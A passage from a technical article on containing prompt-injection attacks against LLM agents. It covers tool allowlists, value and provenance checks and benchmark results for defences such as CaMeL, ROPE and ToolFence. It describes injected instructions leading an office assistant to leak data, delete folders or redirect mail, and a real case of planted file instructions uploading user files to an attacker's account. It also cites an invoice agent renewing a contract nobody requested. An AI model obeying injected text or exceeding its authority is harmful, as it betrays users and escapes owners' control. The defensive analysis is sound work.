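              https://rates.bank.example/today   (exact address, nothing added)
```

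An injected instruction can still make the assistant open the exchange rates, but the assistant can no longer put salaries in the address. If staff also want rates for earlier days, the address has to include a date that the model chooses. The harness would then have to check that the model had supplied only a date.

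## Limiting the tools an agent can call

The office assistant's address policy does not stop attack B, because deleting a folder does not involve contacting a website. A list of permitted tools can stop actions like this. Before running a call, the harness checks whether the tool's name is on the list. If it is not, the harness refuses the call and returns an error to the model. The harness checks only the name, so it does not matter how persuasive the injected instruction was. To avoid failed calls, the harness can also leave unlisted tools out of the descriptions it gives the model, but the protection comes from refusing the calls.

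### When a tool list stops an attack

A tool list blocks only those attacks that need at least one tool outside the list.

An attacker can often reach the same goal in several ways, and the allowlist has to block all of them. Let *P* be the set of permitted tools, and let *N*₁, *N*₂ and so on be the sets of tools that would each be enough to reach the goal. The allowlist prevents the attack only if every *N*ᵢ contains a tool outside *P*.

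In attack A, the agent can steal the salaries by searching the files and then either fetching a page or sending mail. If the company removes only the fetch tool, the attacker can inject an instruction to send an email instead. Removing the file search would block both routes, but the attacker might steal private data from the mailbox instead. The company still needs its address rules for the answer window, because an image there can leak data without a tool call.

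Attack B needs the delete tool, so a list without that tool stops it. Attack C uses the send-mail tool, which the agent needs to send the report. Attack D uses only the tools that read the supplier's correspondence. A list that lets the agent do what the user asked therefore also lets attacks C and D through.

### One list for the deployment or one for each task

The company's list has to include deletion, because some tasks need it:

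```
whole deployment:                        read-mail  search-files  fetch-page  send-mail  delete-file
task "summarise this morning's mail":    read-mail
```

Suppose the harness enforces only the first line. The user asks for a summary, the agent reads the attacker's email, and the model generates a call to delete the project folder. Because `delete-file` is on the list, the harness deletes the folder. The company could prevent this by removing `delete-file`, but then nobody could use the assistant to clear out drafts.

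Now suppose the harness makes a new list for each task. Before the agent opens any mail, the harness prompts a model with the user's request and the descriptions of the five tools to choose the ones the task needs. The model chooses only `read-mail`, and the harness saves that choice as the list. The agent then reads the attacker's email and proposes the deletion as before, but the harness blocks it.

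The model must choose the tools before it reads the email. Otherwise, the attacker could get it to include the deletion tool. The harness should also accept only tools from the deployment list, so that the task list works like a second CSP on a page, which can add restrictions but can't permit anything the first one blocks.

A task list doesn't stop attack B when the task requires deleting files. A user might ask the agent to delete the drafts that a colleague's email describes as out of date. This task needs both `read-mail` and `delete-file`, so if the agent comes across the attacker's email while looking for the colleague's, it can delete the project folder.

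The choice of tools also depends on the request, so it can't be trusted if the request contains an attacker's text. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that a user may paste such text into a request without noticing.

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another option, a system that derives rules from the user's request and asks the user to confirm them before the agent calls its first tool. The rules cover commands, file paths and network destinations. If no rule permits or prohibits a call, the system asks the user instead of refusing it. With this system, five recent models resisted every attack in three sets of tests using malicious web and local content. But the models had resisted at least 92.8% of these attacks without it, so the tests left little room for improvement.

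### The tool filter in AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains the first well-known measurement of a per-task list of tools. Its benchmark has 97 tasks in a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel agency and bank. These tasks are paired with attackers' goals, such as sending someone's security code to a stranger, to make 629 test cases. In each case, the agent comes across an injected instruction while working on the user's task.

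One defence tested in the paper, the tool filter, works like the task list above. The model names the tools it needs before it sees any untrusted data, and can use only those tools afterwards. With the filter, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 7.5% of cases. Without any defence, the same kind of attack succeeded in 57.7% of cases in one of the paper's tables and 47.7% in another, so the filter stopped most attacks on either figure. It didn't seem to make the agent less useful. Under attack, the agent completed about 56% of the users' tasks with the filter and 50% without it.

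Debenedetti and colleagues attribute the result largely to the kinds of task in the benchmark. Many users only wanted the agent to read something, while the attacker needed it to send or change something. But in 17% of cases, the tools required for the user's task were also enough for the attack.

Most of the remaining successful attacks probably came from this 17% of cases. If all of them did, attacks succeeded in about 44% of those cases (7.5 divided by 17), close to the lower figure for an agent with no defence. The containment condition predicts this, because the list gives no protection when the permitted tools are enough to carry out the attack. The calculation is rough, because the model may sometimes have chosen more tools than the task needed.

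The benchmark gave the agent one task at a time. In a longer conversation, an attacker could inject an instruction to wait until the user asks for something that needs the tool the attack uses. For example, the agent could read an instruction in Monday's mail and delete the project folder on Tuesday, when the user asks for help with old drafts. The harness can prevent this by clearing the model's input between tasks, but only if the agent has no lasting memory. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article from the security company Sophos, describes a malicious entry in an agent's memory as a back door that loads in every session.

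### Tasks whose tools are hard to foresee

A per-task list relies on the request to reveal which tools the task will need. Requests in AgentDojo nearly always did. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan because of something it found along the way.

Every task in the AgentDyn benchmark requires the agent to adjust its plan to what it finds along the way. The benchmark has 60 tasks in online shopping, software development and daily life, and 560 test cases. Tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as in AgentDojo, and the agent has about 33 tools to choose from. In one task, a user asks for a payment, and the bank's website shows a message that a verification code has been emailed. The agent then has to read the mailbox, though the request did not mention mail. A tool filter that chose only the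 payment tools would leave the agent unable to finish.

The table shows the results for GPT-4o with no defence and with four defences that derive restrictions from the user's request.

| Defence | What it derives from the request | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool filter | A fixed list of tools | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Rules for tool calls, updated during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
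| DRIFT | A plan, with a check on departures from it | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | A complete program, written in advance | 0% | 0% |

The tool filter cut completed tasks from 32 to 5. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but this is weak evidence of its security because the agent completed no tasks, which gave attackers few opportunities. DRIFT stopped nearly all the attacks and kept more than half of the agent's usefulness, probably because it can accept some steps that were not in the original plan.

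Better models also failed almost every task with the tool filter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the tasks without a defence and none with the filter, while GPT-5.1 fell from 61.7% to 1.7%. These models were also much harder to attack even without a defence. Attacks tailored to the benchmark succeeded 3.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% against GPT-5.1, so the filter would have removed almost all of the models' usefulness to prevent a few attacks in a hundred. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models, and a skilled attacker would probably succeed more often.

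The benchmark is also a hard test for any fixed list, because every task contains a surprise and the researchers told the agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything. In an office, many tasks are predictable, and the harness could ask the user before adding a tool. The results are good evidence that a strict list fails on unpredictable tasks, but they don't show how common such tasks are.

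The steps that the tool filter failed to predict were often intermediate ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts the same 60 tasks by what the request leaves open. Only 12 leave the action itself open, while 30 make the action clear but omit a value, and 18 are fully specified. Even a clear request to make a payment can unexpectedly require a verification code.

One compromise is to allow all reading tools in every task and restrict only the tools that send or change something. The agent could then open the email containing the code. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets read-only calls through and checks where the values in other calls came from. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 36.7% of AgentDyn's tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence and 18.3% with DRIFT. Three of the five researchers also helped create AgentDyn, so they knew its difficulties well when they designed their system.

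A plain tool list with the same exception would probably recover less, because some unforeseen steps also change something. For example, the agent may have to fill in a web form to receive an invoice. The company would also have to decide which tools count as reading. The fetch tool would still need its address rules, since attack A sends data through it.

The harness could also let the agent request a missing tool during the task. In *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a separate model reviews such requests. This lets the agent complete more tasks, but the protection then depends partly on a model's judgement.

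### Choosing the actions in advance

A task's allowlist limits which tools the agent can use, but not how often or in what order. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe stricter designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

The strictest is the action-selector, in which the model reads the user's request and picks from a set of predefined actions, but never sees the results. A shop's chatbot could show a link to the customer's last order or open the page for changing a password. Text in the order records cannot influence the model, because the model never reads it. The office assistant could open the mailbox or a particular folder, but it could not summarise an email, which is most of what the staff want from it.

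In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads any results. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan contains one call that reads the calendar and another that sends an email to the boss's address. An instruction injected into the calendar can't make the agent delete anything, send a second email or change the recipient, but it can change the text of the email, because the model writes that after reading the calendar.

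This stops attack B when the user asks for a summary, because the plan contains no deletion. It helps less when the user asks the agent to delete the drafts a colleague has described as out of date. The plan then has to include a deletion, and the agent must read the mail before it can choose the files, so an attacker could try to make the agent choose the wrong ones.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a fixed plan would limit an email and calendar assistant very little, because its choice of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data. AgentDyn's tasks are built on the opposite assumption. In one of them, a colleague emails the user to ask them to share a meeting summary and schedule another event, and the agent has to carry out those requests.

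The disagreement is partly about what people will delegate. A fixed plan suits an assistant that answers questions and sends messages the user has described, but not one that works through an inbox and carries out the requests it finds there, because the plan would have to come from the messages. A company that offered only the first kind of help would have a much easier security problem.

### Tools that can do almost anything

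One powerful tool can make even a short tool list nearly useless as a limit. With a shell, an agent can run any command the operating system accepts, so a list that contains only `shell` also permits reading, copying and deleting files. A code interpreter permits the same unless its sandbox blocks file access or network connections. A browser tool needs only a few functions for clicking and typing, but with them the agent can send mail, delete stored files or place orders on sites where the user is logged in.

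Almost every attack needs only tools that are already on the allowlist. If the company replaced the office assistant's five tools with a shell, the allowlist would shrink from five entries to one, but attack B would become possible in every task that used the shell.

A developer can try to keep the shell but permit only certain commands. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a command for finding files could let an attacker run arbitrary code if the software doesn't handle its input properly. Attackers can also disguise commands, so ClawGuard checks for signs such as encoded text or a command assembled from fragments, and asks the user about any command that has them. This check partly relies on recognising attacks, which containment was supposed to make unnecessary.

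Replacing the general tool with several narrow ones is more reliable. McKerchar recommends what he calls sealed tools. In his example, the agent can ask for a list of firewall rules by calling a dedicated function. A separate program holds the password, makes the request in a fixed format and returns only the result. The agent chooses the function and selects from its permitted values, but it can't write a different request or see the password.

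Each function now has a limited effect, so the company can see from the allowlist what kinds of action the agent can take. An agent that may view firewall rules cannot change them unless the company also permits a function that changes them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) applies the same idea to a coding agent that may read code, run approved tests and propose changes, but may not merge them into the product.

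The disadvantage is that somebody has to write a tool for every operation the agent needs, and the agent cannot explore an unfamiliar service by trying requests. McKerchar found no single project that provided the whole arrangement, and suggests starting with the three to five most sensitive services. He also notes that a narrow tool can still do harm if an attacker gets the agent to misuse it.

The office assistant has no shell, but its delete tool is broader than it needs to be. The staff want to clear out old drafts, while `delete-file` can remove any file or folder the user has access to. The company can replace it with a narrower tool:

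```
remove:  delete-file     deletes any file or folder the user can delete
add:     discard-draft   moves one file from the user's drafts folder to the recycle bin
```

The harness can now permit `discard-draft` in every task without letting the agent delete the project folder. The fixed deployment list therefore stops attack B, which it couldn't do before. An attacker could still get the agent to discard the user's drafts one by one, but the user could restore them. Users would have to delete other files themselves.

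### Harmless tools in combination

Narrow tools can still be dangerous together. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can only find and move files. A user might need both functions to collect tax documents in one folder. An injected instruction could make the assistant find confidential files and move them to a shared drive that anyone can read.

OpenAI describes a case that involves no attacker. An agent that processes invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. It needs the service to finish its work, so it tries to renew the subscription. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but the renewal would commit the company to a new contract that nobody asked the agent to sign.

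A company can't review every combination of tools. A list of *n* tools has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of one or more, which is 31 for the office assistant's five tools and about 8.6 billion for the 33 tools an agent typically has in AgentDyn. The order of the calls and the values in them matter too. A company can much more easily label each tool once, by what it gives the agent, and then restrict which labels can occur together.

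Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes this approach. It starts from Willison's three conditions for data theft: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. It widens the first to include sensitive systems and the last to include any action that changes something. Under the rule, an agent working on its own may meet at most two of these conditions in one session.

If a task needs all three properties, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them. A new session, which starts without the earlier text, can have a different pair of properties.

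The office assistant has all three properties. The rule covers Attack B even though no data leaves the company, because deleting files counts as changing something.

Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session, provided an attack can't use all three in sequence. For example, an agent could first research a topic on the open web without access to private data, then switch permanently to working with internal systems with its outside communication turned off. An instruction picked up on the web might still influence the agent, but the agent could no longer send the internal data out.

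The office assistant's harness could apply the rule similarly. All the tools start available. Once the agent has read mail from outside the company, the harness asks the user before letting the agent send mail or delete anything. It still checks fetched pages against the address policy. Nobody has to predict which tools the task will need, so an unforeseen step like those in AgentDyn leads to a question for the user instead of a failed task. In attack B, a user who asked for a summary would see a request to delete a project folder and would have good reason to refuse.

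However, the assistant reads outside mail in much of its work, so users would see these questions often. Meta warns that people may approve a request without reading it, and that the rule is hard to apply to agents that run unattended. The rule also does not cover false information in the agent's answer, so it does not stop attack D.

McKerchar suggests approving safe and frequent actions automatically and asking a person only about rare ones that are hard to reverse. Under that policy, the assistant could move a draft to the recycle bin without asking, but would need approval to delete a folder permanently.

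## Checking the values passed to an allowed tool

In attack C, a user asks the office assistant to send the quarterly report to a colleague. The assistant calls `send-mail` with the right report attached but addresses the email to the attacker.

None of the company's lists restricts who receives an email. The tool list has to include `send-mail`, and the address policy does not control the company's mail server, which delivers to any address in the call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the same gap in network sandboxes, where an injected instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible email if the sandbox permits outgoing mail.

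In the ToolFence paper, Li and colleagues call it within-tool hijacking when an attacker keeps the tool the task needs but changes a value passed to it. They compared the tool calls that the task and the attack require in each of AgentDojo's 629 test cases. In 85 cases, the attack uses only tools that the task also needs. Another 20 contain no malicious tool call to compare. Together these make up 16.7% of the cases, which matches the 17% that AgentDojo's designers had counted as attacks a tool list could not prevent. Within-tool hijacking is most common in the banking tasks (42 of 144), where the user and the attacker often both want a payment.

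To stop such an attack, the harness has to check the values in the call as well as the tool's name.

### Fixed limits on a value

The simplest check is a limit that the company sets once for all tasks. For example, the assistant might send mail only inside the company:

```
send-mail:   to, cc, bcc   every address must end in @company.example
```

The harness reads the recipients from the call and compares each one with the rule. It refuses attack C unless the attacker has a company address. The rule has to cover the CC and BCC fields and every address in a list, or the attacker could add an address to a legitimate message. The harness also has to compare the whole domain, because otherwise it would accept `notcompany.example`.

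Fixed limits work well for values with a natural bound, such as the payment amount in the procurement example. They work less well for recipients, because staff also write to customers and suppliers. The company could add a supplier's domain, but an injected instruction could then make the agent send the salaries to that supplier during any task. Listing the domain of a public mail service would allow messages to every account there, including the attacker's.

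*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for such limits. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the values in the call. A condition can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list or match a text pattern. When the agent proposes a call, Progent checks the rules that forbid the tool before those that allow it. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. By default, the agent then receives an error message with the reason, so it can carry on with the user's task.

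A company can write fixed rules in this language, and these rules, including those that allow a tool, take priority over the rules for a single task. If a fixed rule allowed `send-mail` without conditions, a task rule that limited the recipient would have no effect. In CSP, by contrast, a second policy can always restrict a page further. A company using Progent should therefore limit its fixed permissions to harmless tools. Shi and colleagues used fixed permissions in their AgentDojo tests only for tools that read non-sensitive information.

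### Rules written from the user's request

A rule for one task can be much tighter. If a user asks the assistant to send the report to `dana@company.example`, a model can turn the request into this policy:

```
allow   search-files
allow   send-mail      when  to = dana@company.example
```

The model writes the policy before the agent reads any mail, so the attacker cannot influence the policy. Attack C then fails even if the attacker works at the company. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Shi and colleagues found that policies written this way and not changed afterwards cut attack success from 39.9% to 2.5%.

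As with a tool list, the request may not reveal everything the task will need. Progent therefore lets a model propose a new policy as the agent learns more. The attacker's text may influence this proposal, so Progent checks it with an SMT solver, a program that can prove whether one set of logical conditions implies another. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

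*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any other change would permit a call that the old policy blocked, so it needs approval. A user can approve each change, or an administrator can set approval rules in advance.

This guarantee does not stop attack C if the first policy does not restrict the recipient. Suppose the user wants the report to go to whoever chairs Thursday's meeting, so the first policy allows `send-mail` to any address, including the attacker's. An injected instruction could then get the model to restrict the rule to the attacker's address, and the solver would accept the change because it only removes permissions.

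With updates turned on, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.0% of the time. Progent approved every change automatically in that test, so the solver blocked nothing and the result depended on the model's proposals. When a person reviewed the first policy and every added permission, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so the reviewer would have had little to do on tasks like these. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises both ways of writing Progent's policies, because people make mistakes when they write them by hand and model-written updates rely on prompting. It recommends using a separate model, isolated from the agent, to evaluate the updates.

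DRIFT also works from the request. It writes a plan and a checklist of expected values, and a model judges any departure from them. Ma and colleagues show how this can go wrong without an attacker. A user asked an agent to download a document that Lily had shared by email and to send her a summary. The request did not contain Lily's address, so DRIFT's checklist included an invented one. The agent found the real address in Lily's email, but DRIFT rejected it because it did not match the checklist, and the summary went to the invented address.

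### Rules about where a value came from

The right address for Lily was in Lily's email, so a rule written from the request alone could not have included it. A provenance rule avoids this problem by listing the sources a value may come from instead of the value itself. For the office assistant, such a rule might require every recipient to come from the user's request or from an email written by someone named in the request.

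CaMeL, from 2025, applies provenance rules with two models. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, a privileged model reads only the user's request and plans the task, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. The plan is a program in a restricted form of Python. For a request to send Lily the report, it might look like this:

```
mail    = read_mail(sender="Lily")
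address = ask_quarantined_model("Which address does Lily give?", mail)
report  = search_files("quarterly report")
send_mail(to=address, attach=report)
```

Because the plan is fixed in advance, text in the mailbox cannot add a step, but it could still change the contents of `address`. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. It can block sending the report if the address came from an untrusted email.

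CaMeL completed none of the tasks in the AgentDyn study because the program has to anticipate every step. It is also slow. On 200 AgentDojo cases, Li and colleagues measured 81.7 seconds per task with CaMeL and 6.3 seconds with no defence.

PFI (Prompt Flow Integrity) keeps the usual agent loop but hides untrusted text from the planning model behind placeholders. This can also lead the model to pass wrong values to a tool. In one task that Ma and colleagues examined, a user asked an agent to send Alice Miller a list of SSH keys and said that her address was in the inbox. The model saw only placeholders in the inbox, so it made up an address and sent the keys to it.

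### Choosing the trusted sources for each task

ROPE, published in August 2026, lets the model read everything and checks only the calls that change something or send data out. It accepts values from three kinds of source, which Ma and colleagues call trust anchors:

- T1 is the user's request, together with the user's own identity on the platform.
- T2 is content from a source that the user named and the platform has authenticated, such as mail from a verified sender.
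- T3 is the protected part of the user's own records, such as the platform's log of past orders.

ROPE treats everything else as text that an attacker may have written. This includes all the text in any web page or file whose author the platform cannot verify, even if the user named the file.

Before deployment, a model lists the values that could do harm in each tool call and gives each value a default rule, and a person reviews the list. The table shows ROPE's rules with examples from the benchmarks.

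| Rule | Accepted values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `PROMPT` | Values from T1 | A new password |
| `SOURCED` | Values from T1 or T2 | The recipients of an email |
| `RECORD` | Values from T1 or T3 | The number of an order to refund |
| `CONST` or `ONEOF` | One value, or a short list, fixed for the task | The new owner of a code repository, if the user names one |
| `EXPLICIT` | None, unless the request names the target | A repository to delete |
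| `DEST` | Any file path outside credential and system folders | The folder for a download |
| `FREE` | Anything | The text of an email |

At the start of each task, a model called the router reads the request, the list of defaults, and trusted facts about the account, such as the user's contacts. It identifies the sources the user pointed to and replaces any default that does not suit the task. The router never receives the results of tool calls, so text injected into them cannot influence its choices.

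Ordinary software labels each result with the tool that produced it and the sender that the platform recorded, without interpreting the text. Before a call runs, the software looks for each restricted value in the sources that the rule accepts. The whole value has to match, so an email from a trusted sender that mentions `notevil.com` does not authorise `evil.com`. If a call contains a list of recipients, each of them has to pass this check.

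### Attack C under ROPE

Suppose the company adds ROPE to the office assistant, and a user writes, "Send the quarterly report to Dana."

1. The company's list of defaults already says that addresses in `to`, `cc` and `bcc` must come from the request or from a source named in it.
2. The router reads the request and finds Dana in the staff directory. It fixes the `to` field to `dana@company.example` for this task and names no other sources.
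3. The agent looks for the report and comes across the attacker's email. ROPE labels the email with the sender's verified address. The user did not name this sender, so ROPE will not accept any value from the email.
4. The model still reads the whole email and follows the hidden instruction. It proposes a `send-mail` call with the right attachment and the attacker's address.
5. ROPE compares the address with the one the router fixed. They differ, so it blocks the call and returns an error.
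6. The model may try again with Dana's address, which passes. If it adds the attacker under `bcc`, ROPE blocks the call, because that address appears in neither the request nor a named source.

Rewording the email would not help the attacker. Ma and colleagues prove that ROPE's decision about a given value does not depend on how an attacker words untrusted text, and that a value found only in text an attacker can write never reaches a field restricted to the trust anchors.

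The proofs rest on three assumptions. First, the platform's labels must be accurate, so the mail system has to verify senders. A reply that quotes an earlier message could break this assumption, since Lily's email might then contain an attacker's text under Lily's name. Second, the user's records must stay free of attacker-supplied data. If the assistant could add contacts, an injected instruction might put the attacker's address in the directory, and ROPE would accept it in the next task. ROPE therefore has to check what the agent writes to trusted records at least as strictly as it checks the calls that later use them. Third, the list of restricted values must be complete, because an attacker could use any field the company forgot, such as `bcc`.

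Even under these assumptions, ROPE proves only that a value came from an accepted source, and an attacker may be able to choose among accepted values. If a user's request names both Dana and a supplier, and the router accepts either address as a recipient, an injected instruction could make the agent send Dana's document to the supplier.

### What ROPE blocked and what it cost

Ma and colleagues compared ROPE with eleven other defences. These are some of the results on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

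| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| PFI | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 14.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

With three other models as the agent, attacks also succeeded at most 0.3% of the time. Across the four models, the agent with ROPE still completed between 59% and 84% of the tasks that the undefended agent completed.

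Part of ROPE's lead comes from its router, Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model than the agent it protected. With three cheaper routers, including GPT-4o-mini, the agent's own model, ROPE completed between 20.0% and 23.3% of the tasks, only one to three tasks more than DRIFT. Attack success rose to between 1.6% and 5.8% because the cheaper routers relaxed more of the default rules. ROPE's lead also depends on the kind of task. On AgentDojo, where requests usually contain the values the agent needs, Progent and DRIFT also completed many tasks and let few attacks through.

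When ROPE blocks a legitimate call, it is usually because the right value appears only in text an attacker could have written. This explains 83 of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE refused something. In one of them, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill from a website, but the agent never paid it. The account number appeared only in the bill, and ROPE could not determine whether the electricity company or an attacker had written it.

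In 10 other failures, ROPE refused a value, such as the title of a calendar event, because the agent had worded it differently from the request. Ma and colleagues suggest that platforms could reduce the number of these failures by identifying such items with fixed codes instead of phrases.

Across both benchmarks and all the models, 51 attacks still succeeded against ROPE. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, which ROPE does not check. Another 21 put harmful content in a message or record that the user had wanted. For example, a user asked an agent to summarise an article and send the summary to Alice, and an instruction in the article made the agent send Alice a suspicious link as well. ROPE allowed the call because Alice was an approved recipient and the text of a message can be anything. In the other seven, the user had let a sensitive value be determined entirely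 by text that an attacker could write.

### Permissions that the agent can use up

ROPE's rules do not count calls, so the agent could send Alice both the link and the summary. ToolFence, also from 2026, adds a limit on the number of uses. Before the task, a model turns the request into a set of permissions. Each permission names a tool, its type of effect, the stage of the task and the number of uses, and has a rule for each value. A permission for attack C's task might be:

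```
tool:    send-mail
effect:  communication
to:      dana@company.example   (from the request)
body:    free
uses:    1
```

When the agent proposes a call, software looks for a permission that matches the tool and every restricted value. It reserves one use of that permission before the call runs, and a successful call uses it up. Attack C fails because the attacker's address does not match. An attempt to send the same message a second time also fails.

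A rule can also require a value to come from a particular field in the result of a particular tool. The user had asked the agent to use the electricity bill, so such a rule would let it make the payment that ROPE refused. But anyone who can alter the bill could then choose which account receives the money. The legitimate account number and the attacker's would come from the same field, so no provenance rule can distinguish them. The user has to check the number unless the system is set to accept whatever the bill contains.

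The model that reviews requests for missing tools receives only a description of the permission, which specifies where each value must come from but omits the values themselves. The software checks those later. The review mostly affects usefulness. In tests with Llama 3.3 70B on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), turning off the review reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8% and hardly changed attack success. Turning off the checks on values raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%.

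On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut attack success from 21.2% to 0%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 64.3% of tasks with ToolFence and 66.3% with no defence. Tasks took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as with no defence, and 12.95 times as long with CaMeL. ToolFence is faster because most calls match an existing permission and need no further model.

Li and colleagues also tested which forbidden calls the permissions would let through on AgentDojo's banking tasks. All five that got through came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as the new landlord's. Every system described here trusts what the user types, and a fraudster can trick a person into typing a false account number.

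### Attacks designed to get past these checks

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE against a program that repeatedly rewrites an injected instruction and keeps the most successful version. The rewriting hardly affected ROPE, as their proof predicts. It weakened DRIFT much more because DRIFT relies on a model's judgement of the agent's behaviour. With Qwen3-235B as the agent, attack success against DRIFT rose from 7.1% to 28.5%.

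This is good evidence that clever wording does not defeat ROPE, but the program could change only the wording of each attack, not its goal. A real attacker who knew how ROPE worked would pick a goal that ROPE does not block, such as sending a colleague a malicious link from the user's account. Such an attacker's success rate could be much higher than 0.3%.

Both teams also tested their defences on attacks from AgentLAB, a benchmark in which each attack is spread over several steps and mixed with harmless-looking material. None of these attacks succeeded against ROPE. Against ToolFence, 29.4% succeeded with Qwen3-max and 38.3% with Llama 3.3 70B, which was lower than for any other defence in the comparison. The two teams used different parts of the benchmark, so the results do not show that ROPE is safer.

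Li and colleagues trace the ToolFence failures partly to fake options that the agent mistook for normal next steps, and partly to the reviewing model, which sometimes granted overly broad permissions. The attacks had been prepared against a different model and not adapted to ToolFence. An attacker who adapted them might succeed more often.

### Tests by other researchers

The figures for ROPE and ToolFence come from the teams that designed them, and results for older systems vary widely between teams. On ASB, Shi and colleagues reported that 3.9% of attacks succeeded against Progent, while *DRIFT* (2025) reports 15.8% for Progent and 4.8% for its own system.

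The papers on AgentDyn, DRIFT and ROPE all report that CaMeL scored zero on AgentDyn, but two researchers worked on all three. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), by a separate group, found that CaMeL completed 25.3% of AgentDyn tasks with GPT-4o-mini, less than half the 65.0% that an undefended agent completed. That group counted 141 tasks instead of 60, so its result is not directly comparable with the score of zero.

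Progent may have scored low because its policy updates were turned off. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) notes that the software for running Progent on AgentDyn disables them by default. If the earlier tests used that setting, they measured only Progent's first policy, on a benchmark where every task requires a change of plan.

Studies agree more closely that checking values is important. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* also presents its own defence, which checks the goal, the preceding steps and the values of a call. When the researchers stopped it from blocking calls because of a value, attack success rose from 0.06% to 2.49% on AgentDojo and from 0.17% to 2.73% on AgentDyn. The share of tasks the agent completed also rose, by about three percentage points on each benchmark. Li and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they removed the value checks from ToolFence.

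### How much of the policy can stay fixed

Like CSP, ROPE and ToolFence rely on software to enforce their rules, but they let a model set some of the rules for each task. Ma and colleagues measured what the model contributes by replacing ROPE's router with fixed policies, again on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini:

| Policy | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every restricted value must come from the request | 18.3% | 0% |
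| ROPE's default rules, the same for every task | 25.0% | 0% |
| Any value that the agent has found anywhere | 35.0% | 30.6% |
| ROPE with its router | 36.7% | 0.3% |

With only the default rules, the agent completed just over half as many tasks as the undefended agent, and the rules stopped every attack. They also did better than DRIFT, which consults a model throughout the task. A company can therefore write a useful policy in advance, as a website does with CSP, if the policy specifies where each value must come from. The harness then needs a reliable record of where everything the agent reads came from, which a plain list of hosts or tools does not require.

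Adding a router helps only if the router is good. Ma and colleagues tried letting the router tighten the default rules but not relax them. This stopped every attack with every router, but with the three cheaper routers the agent completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of the tasks, fewer than with no router. The difference is four to six of the 60 tasks, so it could partly be chance.

The office assistant can do without a router for its most sensitive value. If the chat window lets staff pick a colleague from the directory, the request will contain the exact address, and one fixed rule is enough:

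```
send-mail:   to, cc, bcc    each address must appear in the user's request;
                            otherwise ask the user
```

This rule stops attack C in every task and still lets staff write to suppliers. If a user asks the assistant to reply to everyone who wanted the report, the harness displays the addresses it found and waits for approval. An attacker's address could still get through if the user does not read the list carefully. The rule does not restrict the text or attachments, so an injected instruction could still make the assistant attach the salary file to Dana's email.

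## Writing a policy, testing it and keeping it current

Somebody has to write the office assistant's rules for addresses, tools and recipients, test whether they keep staff from doing their work, and update them when tools and websites change. Airbnb changed its CSP 222 times in two and a half years, so a company should expect this work to continue for as long as it uses the agent.

### Who should write the policy

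An agent's maker knows what each tool does, and its policy protects customers who never write their own. But one list has to suit every customer, and a mistake in it affects all of them. The maker can also misjudge its own services, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* shows. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could send data to Anthropic's API because the product needs the API to run. An attacker planted a file containing instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude used the key to upload the user's files to that account, and the proxy enforcing the allowlist let the upload through because the destination was listed. Anthropic now rejects requests that lack the session's credential. It advises developers to assume that listing a domain lets an agent use every function the domain offers.

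*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that the user giving an agent its task may have no security expertise. The organisation deploying the agent can employ someone who does, and it knows which suppliers it deals with and which files are sensitive. But its security team writes the rules before it knows the tasks, so it has to choose between broad rules and frequent refusals.

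The user knows what the task is for, and so could write the rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well users do this by asking 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to allow each action, and another did so only for actions a model had flagged. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

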